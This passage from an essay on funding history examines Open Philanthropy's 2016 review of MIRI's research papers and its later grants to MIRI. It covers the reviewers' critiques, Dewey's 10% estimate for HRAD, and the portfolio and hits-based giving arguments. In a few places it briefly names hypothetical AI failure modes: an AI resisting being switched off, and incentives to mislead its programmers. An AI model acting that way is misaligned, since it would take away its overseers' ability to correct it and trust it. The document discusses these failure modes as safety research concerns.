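Soares agreed that the lack of examples was a weakness and offered one. The usual axioms of arithmetic include infinitely many induction axioms. Each says that if a property holds for 0, and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, then it holds for every natural number. Some earlier methods treat all of these axioms as independent. If each had a 90% chance of being true, the chance that a hundred were all true would be below 3 in 100,000, and it would keep falling towards zero as more axioms were added. A reasoner that gives the axioms together zero probability can't work out how likely other statements are if the axioms are true. Inductive coherence avoids this problem.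 The example shows a difference from earlier methods, as requested, but it does not make the program any faster, and Soares did not think the program had to be fast.

The adviser whose review is public doubted that the paper had much to do with safety. A system could overlook many mathematical patterns and still be safe, as long as its uncertainty was well calibrated. A system could also satisfy inductive coherence and still assign certainty to something it had not proved, as long as more computation would eventually correct it. The adviser cared about how a system behaves when it computes for a limited time and then acts, and the paper's guarantees did not cover that.

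The reviewers preferred research on problems in existing learning systems, and gave the example of Q-learning, a common method that estimates how good each action is. Its estimates tend to be too optimistic because it relies on the highest of several uncertain estimates. If ten actions are all worth nothing, the highest of ten noisy estimates will usually be above zero. Researchers had developed a version that corrects this bias, and it had improved the performance of modern systems. The same kind of fault might make a reasoning system overconfident.

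Soares thought this was good research too, but believed the machine learning community would probably do it without MIRI. That is a fair argument about neglectedness, but it does not resolve the adviser's doubt about whether guarantees that hold only in the long run would make a real system safer.

The adviser was less sure than these criticisms may suggest. They thought it "very possible" that they had misunderstood the result, and placed it somewhere between "no special claim to relevance" and "less promising than usual".

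### Learning from results that arrive late

In the other paper on logical uncertainty, Garrabrant, Soares and Jessica Taylor studied how to learn from predictions about very long computations. A program has to work out which forecasters in a pool to follow, but it may wait a long time to find out whether each prediction was right.

A program that learns from a pool of forecasters normally aims to do nearly as well over time as the best of them. Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor showed that no program can guarantee this if the delays before it sees results keep growing. One of Open Philanthropy's external reviewers thought this was easy to see, but another was not convinced by the example in the paper. If the program makes one prediction a day and the result of the nth prediction takes eⁿ days to arrive (e is about 2.718), it has seen only 13 results after a million days.

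Delays can also make a bad forecaster look good. Suppose that one coin toss decides the first ten results, a new toss decides the next hundred, another decides the next thousand, and the program receives each batch of results only after the batch is over. If the third toss is heads, a forecaster who always predicts heads gets a thousand successes at once, even though they amount to one toss. A program that follows whoever has the best record will now follow that forecaster. It should follow one who gives heads a 50% chance before each new batch.

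Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor got a positive result by assuming that one forecaster in the pool always makes the best prediction the available evidence allows. Their program compares forecasters in pairs, on predictions chosen to be independent of one another. The difference between the two forecasters' errors fluctuates randomly, but if one of them is the ideal forecaster, it drifts in that forecaster's favour. Eventually, the program predicts as well as the ideal forecaster.

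One external reviewer found several gaps in the proof and said that nobody could yet be sure the result was valid, although the proof could probably be repaired with considerable effort. The reviewer thought that in one step Garrabrant, Soares and Taylor had misapplied a limit that holds only for numbers chosen in advance, and suggested a correction. For example, the chance of getting at least eight heads in ten coin tosses is about 5%, but someone who tosses the coins first and then sets the target to the number of heads they got is certain to reach it.

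Soares accepted that the proof was "a bit lax". Taylor published clarifications, which MIRI added to the paper. Soares said they confirmed two other steps that the reviewer had questioned, but he did not mention the mistake about the limit.

The reviewers thought the result was easy to obtain. The one who found the gaps estimated that a junior professor or postdoc with the right background could replicate it in a couple of weeks and write a correct proof in another month or two. Another thought any competent graduate student with mathematical maturity could do it "in a day or two" and that it added very little to existing knowledge. Soares called the second review "quite good" and agreed with almost all of it.

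The same two reviewers disagreed about how new the problem was. One believed that this was the only paper to consider unlimited delays. The other listed nine earlier papers and theses on delayed results and pointed out that some of their methods already covered unlimited delays, as long as the delays did not grow too quickly. This reviewer also asked why MIRI had not tried the simplest standard method, which gives more weight to forecasters whose past predictions were better. Soares replied that the paper includes an example designed to defeat that method, which works like the series of coin tosses. If he is right, the reviewer missed part of the proof's purpose despite reading it closely enough to find errors.

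The reviewer's best objection, which does not depend on those details, is that the proposed solution assumes infinitely many forecasters and unlimited computation, even though the problem is interesting because reasoners have limited computing power. The reviewer called this "rather intriguing if not self-defeating".

The adviser whose review is public was more sympathetic to MIRI's aims. They saw a good reason to study logical uncertainty. A learning system that considers only simple explanations may leave out the true one. Considering an enormous range of explanations makes this less likely, but leaves the system too little computing power to compare them properly. A theory of logical uncertainty might show how far to trust the shortcuts it has to take. The adviser still suspected that even a very large range of explanations would be wrong in some subtle way, and would rather build systems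 that could tolerate such mistakes. They thought that it was worthwhile for somebody to pursue MIRI's approach, but that this paper hardly advanced it. The paper assumed that a forecaster who does well on short computations also does well on long ones, and that assumption removes much of the problem.

Soares was interested in the two papers on logical uncertainty because they did not fit together, and he did not claim that either was compelling on its own. Inductive coherence makes a reasoner respect logical relations, for instance by ensuring that the probabilities of claims that exclude each other never add up to more than 1. The work on delays lets a reasoner learn from patterns, such as the roughly equal frequency of each digit of pi. The simplest methods for doing these two things turned out to be incompatible, and MIRI's attempts to combine them led to a solution, logical induction.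 The adviser who reviewed inductive coherence also thought this conflict might be more interesting than the paper. The reviewers had to assess the two papers separately, and only Christiano and Dewey reviewed logical induction.

### The overall verdict

Open Philanthropy reported that both groups of reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Fallenstein and Kumar's paper was an exception, and an unpublished draft by Vadim Kosoy on approximating probabilities received very mixed reviews. Together, the five results seemed comparable to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers expected a supervised student to be substantially more productive.

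The advisers generally did not think that solving the agenda's problems would be crucial for reducing the risk. Some thought that solving them could help but would be difficult. They strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led within 20 years to transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did. In that case, theorists would have little time to develop an alternative and persuade engineers to adopt it. The advisers did not say how likely this scenario was, so they could agree on this point and still hold quite different views of the agenda as a whole.

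Open Philanthropy concluded that MIRI had made relatively limited progress and that its agenda had little potential to reduce AI risk compared with other research Open Philanthropy might fund. It considered the second conclusion particularly tentative.

The comparison with a graduate student annoyed some readers who otherwise agreed with much of the assessment. Cotton-Barratt (2016), in *Why I'm donating to MIRI this year*, called it "bemusingly unfair". He thought much of MIRI's achievement was in stating vague problems precisely, and that once this was done the solutions were sometimes not technically hard. Progress is also easier in an established field, where a supervisor can suggest questions that are likely to have answers. He knew mathematics PhD students at Oxford and found it plausible that some of the most talented could have matched MIRI's output, but he thought most readers would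 imagine a much weaker student.

His complaint is reasonable when applied to the comparison, which mostly measures how hard the theorems were, but it applies less well to the reviews. The external reviewer who objected most strongly to inductive coherence did so partly because nobody had explained why its requirements were the right ones, which is a criticism of how MIRI had stated the problem. The reviewer who found gaps in the paper on delays also thought the paper poorly modeled the problem MIRI wanted to solve.

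Comparing one to three years of a student's work with MIRI's 2015 budget of $1.65 million would be misleading, because the five results were only part of MIRI's output and Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff.

### What MIRI expected the reviewers to say

Before the reviews began, Nick Beckstead of Open Philanthropy asked MIRI to predict the results. Soares gave rough probabilities that an external reviewer would call each paper good, bad or "meh", and left out logical induction, which had no external reviewer.

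| Paper | Bad | Meh | Good | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reflection in a theorem prover | 25% | 65% | 10% | One very favourable review |
| Inductive coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Two lukewarm reviews |
| Learning with unbounded delays | 35% | 57% | 8% | Two unfavourable reviews |
| Kosoy's draft | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed reviews, not public |

His figures imply an average of 0.66 favourable reviews among the five that are public, and there was one. He was about right on the number but wrong about which paper would get it, because he had expected most reviewers not to understand the paper on reflection. He also predicted, more specifically, that reviewers would criticise the paper on delays for ignoring standard simplifications, and they did. He said he would be "quite surprised" if anybody found that paper incorrect, apart from typos, but at least one reviewer did.

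MIRI argued that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed without long discussions, whether or not it had made substantial progress. If so, an unimpressed reviewer is weak evidence against the work. Soares, who believed in the research, put the chance of a bad or lukewarm review of inductive coherence at 80%. Suppose a sceptic would have put it at 95%. One such review then favours the sceptic by a factor of 95/80, or about 1.2, and two independent ones by about 1.4. Someone who started at 50% should end up only about 59% confident that the sceptic is right.

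The sceptic's 95% is made up, and the calculation considers only whether a review was favourable. The reviewers' reasons are also evidence. If a reviewer finds a gap in a proof, that is evidence about MIRI's work whether or not the reviewer likes its approach. If bad reviews barely count against the research, donors need another way to find out whether it is succeeding. Open Philanthropy considered this and saw no compelling alternative beyond the long conversations it was already having with MIRI and other safety researchers.

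In the email that Soares published, Yudkowsky gave a different reason to discount the reviews. He thought a difficult proof was often a sign that researchers were still confused and "grasping at complicated results". Because he expected the useful ideas to be simple, he thought a reviewer who had not spent years on the problem would probably find them obvious. He mentioned a proposal by the researcher Stuart Armstrong for making an AI indifferent to whether people switch it off. MIRI had found that it did not work at all, but Yudkowsky considered it a lot of progress because it gave people a definite problem to solve.

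If Yudkowsky is right, how hard a result was to produce doesn't show how much progress it represents. It then doesn't matter that a graduate student could have proved the theorem about delays in two days, or that only 20 people could have started Fallenstein and Kumar's project, so even MIRI's best review is weak evidence of progress. Reviewers can still judge whether an idea, simple or not, reveals anything about real systems, and the published reviews of the two papers on logical uncertainty were mostly negative on that question.

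### The dispute over the choice of papers

Soares remembered the selection differently from Open Philanthropy. He had intended inductive coherence and the work on delays to count as a single result, since MIRI's interest was in the conflict between them. His fifth choice was a paper by Jan Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein on the "grain of truth" problem in game theory. In that problem, players who learn about each other need to give at least some probability to what their opponents actually do, which is hard to arrange when the opponents are reasoning about them in equally complex ways. Soares put the chance of a favourable external review of this paper at 40% or more, higher than for anything the external reviewers read.

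Open Philanthropy did not include MIRI's related work on the foundations of game theory in the review. Cotton-Barratt, who was impressed by that work, guessed that it was left out because one of Open Philanthropy's advisers had been an author. Christiano had indeed written an earlier paper on the subject with Taylor and Fallenstein.

In an online discussion later that year, a critic asked why MIRI had not sent the papers most likely to impress academics, when technical quality was what people doubted. Soares called it an honest miscommunication. MIRI had released only ten papers on its technical agendas between January 2015 and March 2016, so it had few to choose from. Soares had tried to warn Open Philanthropy that the two papers on logical uncertainty were a poor measure of MIRI's technical ability. Open Philanthropy's staff thought he meant only that the external reviews would be uninformative,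 and they gave weight to the advisers' comments on the same papers.

The critic thought MIRI was more likely to be working on the wrong problems, or not doing much good research, than to have been misunderstood. Dewey had worked with MIRI before and was still unconvinced after spending 100 hours on its agenda. Soares partly blamed himself. Partway through the process, Dewey had written down what he had understood so far, and it often differed from what Soares had meant to convey.

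His explanation makes it more plausible that the reviewers undervalued the research, but it also raises a problem for MIRI's larger plan, which hoped to change how people built AI. If somebody who knew MIRI and had 100 hours to spare could not follow the case for its research, busy engineers at AI companies were unlikely to follow it.

A better choice of papers would probably have improved the verdict on MIRI's technical skill. It would have improved the verdict on relevance less, because the advisers who praised Fallenstein and Kumar's work still doubted that it addressed a real problem.

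### What the reviewers could judge

The external reviewers were well placed to find errors and to judge how new and how difficult a result was, though they did not always agree on novelty. One or two people read each paper, so different reviewers might have reached different opinions. The advisers had the harder task of judging whether the work would make future AI safer, and nobody could check their answers.

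MIRI's papers also left out some of what it knew. A commenter on Cotton-Barratt's essay had learned a lot about MIRI's approach at one of its workshops and could explain an idea from it "at a party fairly easily", but had failed to write it up. Another commenter, who was on MIRI's board, argued that AI safety researchers had not yet agreed on what counted as good work. In such a field, even good research can take years to become clear to outsiders.

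MIRI's staff repeatedly failed to explain one of their ideas to Cotton-Barratt, then succeeded more than a year later. He had also once thought that decision theory was largely irrelevant to AI safety, but he came to see ways it could matter. He still counted a failed explanation as some evidence against an idea, since natural and correct ideas tend to be easier to explain. He suspected that MIRI put too little effort into explaining its foundations and sometimes tried to persuade readers of its approach when it should have told them how the approach might fail.

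According to Open Philanthropy, Christiano had thought about these problems for longer than the other advisers and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. He may have understood it better, but people who have spent years on a subject are also more likely to think it matters.

A donor can learn much less from the reviews about whether AI safety research in general was tractable. Open Philanthropy did not thoroughly review MIRI's newer machine learning agenda, because MIRI had done very little work on it yet. The advisers also rated each paper against other approaches to AI safety, so "less promising than usual" means only that a donor could probably find something better. A paper could be rated about as promising as the rest even if every approach were hopeless.

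The adviser who found Fallenstein and Kumar's work fairly typical thought that most AI safety research was speculative and would be useful only if AI developed in a particular way, which is a reason for caution about the whole field. But when Open Philanthropy asked what would be better than MIRI's papers, the advisers named research that people could do with existing methods, such as correcting the optimism of Q-learning or designing systems that fail less badly when a problem is too hard to compute. The adviser who reviewed the work on delays listed several such papers, some by Christiano and Steinhardt, and admitted that the selection was "very biased".

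## How the funder weighed the reviews, and why it still paid

In 2016, Open Philanthropy considered giving MIRI up to about $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have closed much of MIRI's funding gap and paid for four to six more full-time researchers. It decided against this mainly because of its doubts about agent foundations. Instead, it gave $500,000 for one year, with a strong chance of renewal, and admitted that one could argue for any amount between nothing and $1.5 million a year.

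MIRI could have carried on without the grant. It was spending around $2 million a year, expected to raise almost as much from other donors, and had about $2.5 million in reserve. Open Philanthropy chose $500,000 largely to signal that it saw substantial value in MIRI without endorsing it fully. It expected to give similar amounts to academic groups that were good but not among the very best. The size of the grant is therefore a poor guide to how much risk Open Philanthropy thought the research would remove.

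### What the $500,000 was for

Two of Open Philanthropy's reasons for the grant depended on MIRI's research being useful. The first was that Open Philanthropy was unsure of its assessment, because few people were clearly qualified to judge the work and MIRI had thought about the problem for much longer than most. If the research was better than it looked, a grant could do a lot of good, since traditional funders were unlikely to support such work. The second was that the research might improve. MIRI had worked full-time on technical questions only since 2013, most of its researchers were fairly new, and some of them had just turned to machine learning. But Open Philanthropy was not confident that MIRI would add much in machine learning, where it would have less of an advantage over other groups.

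The remaining reasons would have held even if agent foundations proved worthless. Open Philanthropy thought MIRI got more technical people to think carefully about AI safety, mostly without drawing them away from leading AI companies, where it guessed they would be more useful. MIRI's staff also considered catastrophic accidents more likely, and general safety measures harder to build, than others in the field did, so they might notice ways standard approaches could fail.

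Some of the money was a reward for past work. Open Philanthropy's advisers and decision-makers generally agreed that MIRI deserved some support for having explained the value alignment problem early and in detail. MIRI had also given substantial early help to two other organisations that Open Philanthropy funded, the Center for Applied Rationality and SPARC, and its senior staff had spent a lot of time on the review itself. GiveWell sometimes pays charities for taking part in its evaluations, and Open Philanthropy thought MIRI had put in several times the usual effort, though it said this would not have justified the whole $500,000.

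Rewarding past work and paying for staff time may be fair, but neither makes future research more likely to reduce risk. The case for adding researchers is relevant to the cause's tractability, because new researchers might later find a better agenda than MIRI's. Open Philanthropy did not say how much of the grant each reason accounted for, so the total doesn't show what it would have paid for the research alone.

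MIRI (2016) acknowledged that the grant "isn't a full endorsement" and said the reviewers' criticisms were generally reasonable. It still planned to use the grant, along with other donations, to double its research team. Because the grant was for general support, it could fund an expansion of MIRI's work on agent foundations despite Open Philanthropy's doubts about that work.

### The researchers MIRI may have put off

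Open Philanthropy also thought MIRI had done harm. MIRI often communicated in idiosyncratic and undiplomatic ways, and some of its staff had at times behaved unprofessionally. Open Philanthropy believed this had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of value alignment. Others had become reluctant to work on AI safety because they feared being associated with MIRI. Open Philanthropy thought more such harm was possible.

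This harm counts against the hope that MIRI would enlarge the field. If a grant lets MIRI hire five people, but its manner puts off ten academics who would otherwise have worked on safety, the field gets smaller. Machine learning has many thousands of researchers, so MIRI would have to discourage only a tiny fraction of them to cancel out its own recruits. Open Philanthropy gave no numbers or examples, and MIRI had also interested people in the problem when few others were trying to, so the net effect could have gone either way.

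As Open Philanthropy became more involved in AI safety, it planned to ask for more of MIRI's time, partly to raise these concerns. This would help only if MIRI listened. A larger grant could also have made the problem worse by suggesting that a major foundation endorsed MIRI's approach.

### Dewey's one-in-ten estimate

In *My current thoughts on MIRI's "highly reliable agent design" work*, Dewey (2017) tried to quantify Open Philanthropy's doubts. He led its technical AI safety work and was writing about ten months after the first grant. He agreed with MIRI that existing theories of ideal reasoning were unsatisfactory, that some design mistakes could cause a catastrophe, and that people should be very worried about an advanced AI unless they understood enough about what it was doing to be confident in it. But he doubted that highly reliable agent design (HRAD) would provide that understanding.

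Dewey started with a credence of about 25% that HRAD would apply to advanced AI systems at all. He had found no case of anyone using a complete theoretical description of an AI system to predict, explain or fix its faults. The best-known such description is AIXI, a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that would need unlimited computing power. Two accomplished machine learning researchers had told him that AIXI inspired their work, but he considered inspiration a much weaker benefit than the one MIRI had in mind. He also thought that if HRAD was going to help with advanced AI, some of its early results should already help with existing systems.

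Much of the 25% came from the possibility that advanced AI would look quite different from today's machine learning, and Dewey did not know how to get much evidence about that. In a comment under his essay, he did suggest testing whether HRAD could help work out how systems like AlphaGo might fail. AlphaGo, the program that had beaten leading players at Go, cannot calculate every continuation of a game, so it has to estimate what the rules imply, which is a form of logical uncertainty. If HRAD had passed this test, it would have provided some of the evidence that the reviewers had found missing.

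Dewey's next concern was that HRAD lacked support among AI researchers. MIRI's reputation and unusual writing style might explain some of this, and if MIRI had put people off, as Open Philanthropy believed, their indifference would be weaker evidence against HRAD. But the reviewers had generally described the papers accurately, and academics had taken up other topics on MIRI's agenda, such as teaching AI systems values and keeping them correctable. Dewey did see one counterexample in MIRI's work on decision theory, which he was fairly sure was a major advance in philosophy even though few philosophers had adopted it.

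Given both concerns, he estimated about a 20% chance that HRAD would significantly help people build safe AI when advanced AI first became possible. This assumed that HRAD was highly mature by then and that people had done relatively little other safety research.

Dewey's last adjustment was for other research, mainly on training a system to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. He thought this approach was about 75% likely to be more promising than HRAD. He borrowed part of the argument from Christiano, who thought an AI would not need to understand people perfectly. Even with a very rough idea of what they want, it could tell that they would not approve of it killing them, and it could ask them when it was unsure. If this approach worked, HRAD would have little left to contribute. Dewey therefore lowered his credence in HRAD to about 10%, the figure he thought should guide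 funding decisions.

Dewey's 10% is twice what multiplying the other numbers would give. If HRAD can help only in the 25% of cases where other research is not more promising, and its chance of helping is the same in those cases as in the rest, the result is 20% × 25%, or 5%.

There are several ways to reach 10%. HRAD might keep a third of its usefulness even when other research is better, which gives 20% × (25% + 75%/3) = 10%. Or HRAD might have a 40% chance of helping in the cases where learning from humans disappoints, and 40% × 25% is also 10%. The second possibility fits Dewey's remark that serious problems with learning from humans would make him more optimistic about HRAD, but he did not present a calculation. He also deferred somewhat to MIRI's researchers, whose thinking he respected and who were much more optimistic than he was. He thought it would be a mistake to put only a 1% chance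 on their views being closer to the truth than his.

The 10% is one well-informed person's judgement, and Dewey expected some of it to be wrong. Open Philanthropy's other staff, its advisers and MIRI had commented on an earlier version. Many of them disagreed with its arguments or numbers, and sometimes with one another.

The 10% estimate also assumes that HRAD has already matured, so the chance that a grant would help is lower. If, hypothetically, an extra $1 million raised the chance of HRAD maturing in time from 20% to 21%, it would raise the chance of significant help by 0.1 percentage points, or 1 in 1,000. Someone who thought HRAD needed decades of work would get a much smaller number from the same 10%.

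### How much HRAD research to pay for

Dewey considered three factors besides his low credence in HRAD when judging how much money it should get. He expected most of the value of Open Philanthropy's current spending on technical AI safety to come from producing more people who understood both machine learning and the risks. HRAD was significantly worse for this than other safety research because it had attracted so little interest from AI researchers. But others were more likely to neglect it, so a donor's money would make more difference if it turned out to matter. MIRI could also expand as soon as it had the money, while other technical safety work tended to also need a lot of Open Philanthropy's staff time.

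He was excited to support some HRAD research, enough to keep gathering evidence about whether the work applied to advanced AI and to let other researchers encounter it. He thought MIRI was already about the right size for this, and he was ambivalent about funding its growth.

Dewey expected the return on early technical grants to come more from the people the work attracted or trained than from its immediate results. Field-building is a reasonable basis for funding a young field, but it leaves open whether those people will find something useful to do. Dewey also thought that a research direction had to be among the most promising available to be good for field-building, so a funder cannot use the argument to justify funding an agenda that it expects to fail.

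### The replies from MIRI and others

In the discussion under Dewey's essay, Soares replied that Dewey had given a decent summary of why MIRI prioritised HRAD, but he wanted to change the emphasis. He feared that designers of advanced AI would make choices that seemed minor but made the system extremely hard to align. He compared this to a small decision that programmers made in the early 1970s. The C programming language marks the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of recording its length. If the marker is missing, or the text is longer than a program allows for, the program can run past the space it has set aside. Decades later, this choice was still a major source of security holes.

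He did not expect an advanced AI to need flawless code or a proof of safety. He thought that if a careful team failed, it would most likely be because they could not build the system at all, or could easily see that the system was misaligned but could not work out how to fix it in a reasonable time. This makes MIRI's case easier to believe than if it depended on a hidden flaw. It also leaves a larger role for experimental research, because a team that can see the problem can run tests on it.

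Dewey asked which foreseeable failures HRAD would prevent. MIRI's side named some categories, such as goals that stop matching what people want as the system becomes more capable, and incentives to mislead the programmers. But they said there was usually no simple link between one open problem and one failure. They hoped that a better general understanding, for example of logical uncertainty, would help with many failures at once.

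This may be how basic research works, but it gives a donor no list of dangers to check progress against. In 2016, Open Philanthropy said it would probably want an easier-to-evaluate case for MIRI's research within two years, unless MIRI had impressive results in machine learning or had done good in some other way. An agenda with such general benefits is unlikely to provide that case.

Other comments concerned the 75%. One commenter worried that Christiano's approach looked better than MIRI's only because fewer people had looked for flaws in it. Christiano was the only person working on it, and it had received at most a tenth as much online discussion as MIRI's. Some people at MIRI had apparently examined his ideas but not published their criticisms. The commenter thought it was too early to use his approach as a reason to value MIRI's work less.

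Christiano accepted the basic point but thought his proposals were easier to criticise because they were more concrete, and he was already writing code. He also expected many of his problems to come up in MIRI's approach. A logical inductor, for instance, might be unreliable in some of the same ways as a machine learning system. If so, researchers should work on the shared problems before decision theory or logical uncertainty. Another commenter pointed out that Christiano had also spent far fewer words defending his approach than MIRI had. Dewey thought the original worry had some merit, but he still found the arguments for Christiano's work more solid, even though Christiano was the only one making them.

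The worry is a good reason to be less sure of the 75%. Lowering it to 50% would give 20% × 50%, or Dewey's 10%. But even if no other research were available, Dewey's estimate for HRAD would rise only to 20%, so the comparison with Christiano's work was not the main source of his doubt.

### Larger grants from 2017 to 2020

Three months after Dewey said he was ambivalent about paying for MIRI to grow, Open Philanthropy more than doubled its yearly support. It made two more awards, in 2019 and 2020.

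| Year | Grant | Period | Average per year | Main stated reason for the amount |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $500,000 | To signal substantial but limited support |
| 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1,250,000 | A very positive review of logical induction |
| 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | about $1,330,000, on top of the 2017 grant | A committee's averaged votes |
| 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | about $3,850,000 | A committee's averaged votes |

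The reviewer behind the 2017 increase was a machine learning researcher interested in AI safety and generally regarded in the field as outstanding. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone with comparable credentials who was as excited about MIRI's technical work. It remained sceptical of the research on balance, but thought there was now a much more robust case that the work had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. It had also made several other AI safety grants by then, so it worried less that a large grant to MIRI would look like an outsized endorsement.

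How much one enthusiastic review should change a funder's mind depends on how many people the funder asked, which Open Philanthropy did not report. As an illustration, each suitable reviewer might have a 20% chance of being this enthusiastic if the research is valuable and a 5% chance if it is not. If Open Philanthropy asked only one person, the review is four times as likely if the research is valuable, which raises a 10% credence in its value to about 31%. If it asked 20 people, the chance of finding at least one enthusiast was 99% if the research is valuable and 64% if it is not, so the review raises the same credence only to about 15%.

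Open Philanthropy said that it would not generally offer another lab a comparable grant on the basis of such a review. It said this review mattered because of what it already thought of MIRI's values, record and distinctive perspective. But many of those considerations had little to do with whether HRAD would make AI safer.

An outsider can learn even less about the research from the reasons given for the next two awards. The 2019 grant, recorded in Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019), paid for alignment research, a summer fellows programme, workshops and internships. In both 2019 and 2020, Open Philanthropy said it saw the basic pros and cons much as before. A committee of its staff and trusted outside advisers set the amounts of both grants.

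Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support* describes how members read what each organisation had submitted, discussed it, and voted on how to divide a set budget among the organisations, with the option of saving some for later. Open Philanthropy averaged their votes, so one enthusiast could raise a grant above what most members thought right. If four members voted to give $2 million and a fifth voted to give $12 million, the grant would be $4 million. The votes also compared MIRI with other organisations in the same group, so MIRI could receive a larger grant without anyone becoming more optimistic about HRAD.

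Open Philanthropy adopted this method partly because it was very unsure how much to give and felt that it was not vetting these organisations as well as it wanted. It added that individual donors sometimes thought its investigations were deeper than they were. In 2016, it had expected to reassess MIRI in more depth after two years, but it described no reassessment when it announced the 2019 and 2020 grants. Donors who inferred from the growing sums that Open Philanthropy had checked the research and been persuaded by it were probably mistaken.

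MIRI had also grown. According to MIRI (2020), the new grant and the remainder of the 2019 grant came to $4.38 million a year, about 60% of its predicted budget for the next two years. That implies a budget of about $7.3 million a year, up from $2 million in 2016. Open Philanthropy's yearly support had risen almost ninefold, and its share of MIRI's budget had risen from about a quarter to about 60%.

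Open Philanthropy's stated view of the research changed only once, in 2017. It had previously seen little potential in agent foundations compared with other work, but now saw a more robust case that the research had a small chance of being very valuable. These views are compatible, and neither implies that MIRI's agenda was the best use of money, even within AI safety.

### The portfolio argument

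A funder whose other projects all depend on the same assumption might support a research programme that doesn't, even if it expects that programme to fail. *Portfolio Approach to AI Safety Research* (Krakovna, 2017) argued that different teams should tackle AI safety from different perspectives, since nobody knows what advanced systems will look like. Safety researchers at companies tended to assume that future systems would resemble present ones, while MIRI's researchers relied less on this assumption. Krakovna considered MIRI's research quite useful because it relied on a combination of assumptions that no other group was exploring.

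Whether an unusual project deserves money still depends on its chance of success and on what the funder has already supported. Suppose there is a 70% chance that advanced AI will resemble today's systems. If it does, each project that relies on the resemblance has an independent 50% chance of making AI safe. If it doesn't, those projects have no chance. The first such project adds 35 percentage points to the overall chance of success, the second 17.5, the third about 9 and the fourth about 4. A theoretical project that has a 20% chance of working, but only if advanced AI is different, adds 6 points, so funding it is better than funding the fourth project but not any of the first three.

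On these numbers, a funder should start with research on existing systems and add some theory later. In practice, it may not have to wait to fund theory, because Open Philanthropy could not always use money to expand experimental research as quickly as it could expand MIRI. The example also shows that the portfolio argument cannot justify unlimited growth, because a second theoretical project adds less if it relies on the same assumptions as one already funded.

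Krakovna listed other assumptions that few people were exploring, for instance that advanced AI would consist of many separately trained parts. Her argument supports those projects as much as MIRI's. It also requires that the assumptions be reasonable, which some of Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted in HRAD's case. She compared only AI safety projects, so her argument does not show that a donor should choose AI safety over another cause. A donor who took diversification seriously might well fund pandemic prevention too.

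### Funding projects that will probably fail

In a 2016 essay on "hits-based giving", which Open Philanthropy published as an account of its own approach, Karnofsky had said he was open to supporting work that was more than 90% likely to fail, as long as a success would do enough good. In his example, a $1 million grant certain to prevent 500 deaths is as good as one with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000. He suspected that a few enormous successes accounted for much of what philanthropy had achieved, and that they could make up for many failures.

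This was a change for Karnofsky, who had once told the Singularity Institute that plans without feedback usually fail. In another post for Open Philanthropy that year, he said his views on several matters had changed fairly dramatically, including how much weight to put on metrics and feedback loops.

His examples included the Rockefeller Foundation's support for agricultural research, which many people credit with starting the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's funding of early research behind the contraceptive pill. He acknowledged that the list might leave out many failures, but noted that he had chosen from a fairly small number of prominent philanthropists. The results in both examples were also easier to test than those of HRAD. Plant breeders can measure a harvest and a clinical trial can show whether a pill prevents pregnancy, but nobody could run a comparable test of whether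 a theory of ideal reasoning would make a future machine safer.

Karnofsky's essay also describes his ideal grant, in which a trusted staff member who knows the field deeply is very excited about someone whose unusual approach few others appreciate, and has good answers about how it might fail. MIRI had the unusual approach, but Dewey was not very excited about HRAD, even after studying the case for it at length. Karnofsky thought a funder should be willing to side with some experts against others, but that having no experts on its side would be a bad sign. By that standard, the favourable 2017 review of logical induction removed one objection to funding MIRI.

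He also advised funders to consider how much damage a project could do if it were misguided. For MIRI, that included discouraging mainstream researchers from working on the subject. Even modest harm can make a project with a small chance of success not worth funding.

A funder who is willing to back long shots still needs to compare them. Karnofsky told funders to assess importance, neglectedness and tractability, because each made a large success more likely. He also found it arrogant when people implied that their favourite causes were clearly the best. Suppose the same donation could buy either a 10% chance of success with HRAD or a 30% chance of an equally large success in preventing pandemics. Under hits-based giving, the donor should not reject either project merely because it will probably fail, and should choose the work on pandemics.

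## Whether other workable research existed at the time

HRAD was only one way to study AI safety, so a donor who doubted it still had to consider other research in the field before prioritising pandemics instead. The case for AI safety therefore depended on what research existed at the time. A research programme that appeared in 2016 could support ranking AI first in 2017, but not in 2012, when people could only have hoped for something like it.

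### The 2015 grants

In mid-2015, the Future of Life Institute awarded $6.5 million to 37 researchers, an average of about $176,000 each. According to Open Philanthropy, the organisers had told finalists that requests under $100,000 were more likely to succeed. Grants of this size might pay for a student or a research assistant, but not for a new laboratory.

Several winners could start with existing methods. Thomas Dietterich of Oregon State University planned to work on systems that detect when something is unlike their training. Stefano Ermon of Stanford worked on programs that judge how certain they should be. Another project would study systems that do what a human operator would have chosen, without consulting the operator every time. Researchers at IDSIA, a Swiss AI laboratory, wanted to test whether self-improving programs kept to their constraints under pressure. They thought mathematical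 proofs about such programs relied on unrealistic assumptions, so their approach was close to the opposite of MIRI's.

The money also paid for forecasts of AI progress, workshops on machine ethics and a one-day summit in Washington on the future of work, so technical research received less than $6.5 million.

The grants show that by 2015 academics could propose AI safety projects that used ordinary methods, but not that the projects would reduce any risk. Open Philanthropy planned to follow the grantees' publications, but did not expect to be able to judge their success with confidence, because the full benefits depended on how the field developed in the long run. Publications can show that researchers are making progress on their questions, but a workable agenda also needs answers that will make later systems safer, which is much harder to check.

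### Two agendas from 2016

On 4 May 2016, MIRI announced that half of its research team would spend most of the next year asking what would happen if methods like present-day machine learning led to AI with human-level general reasoning. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) describes eight topics that it says "appear tractable today".

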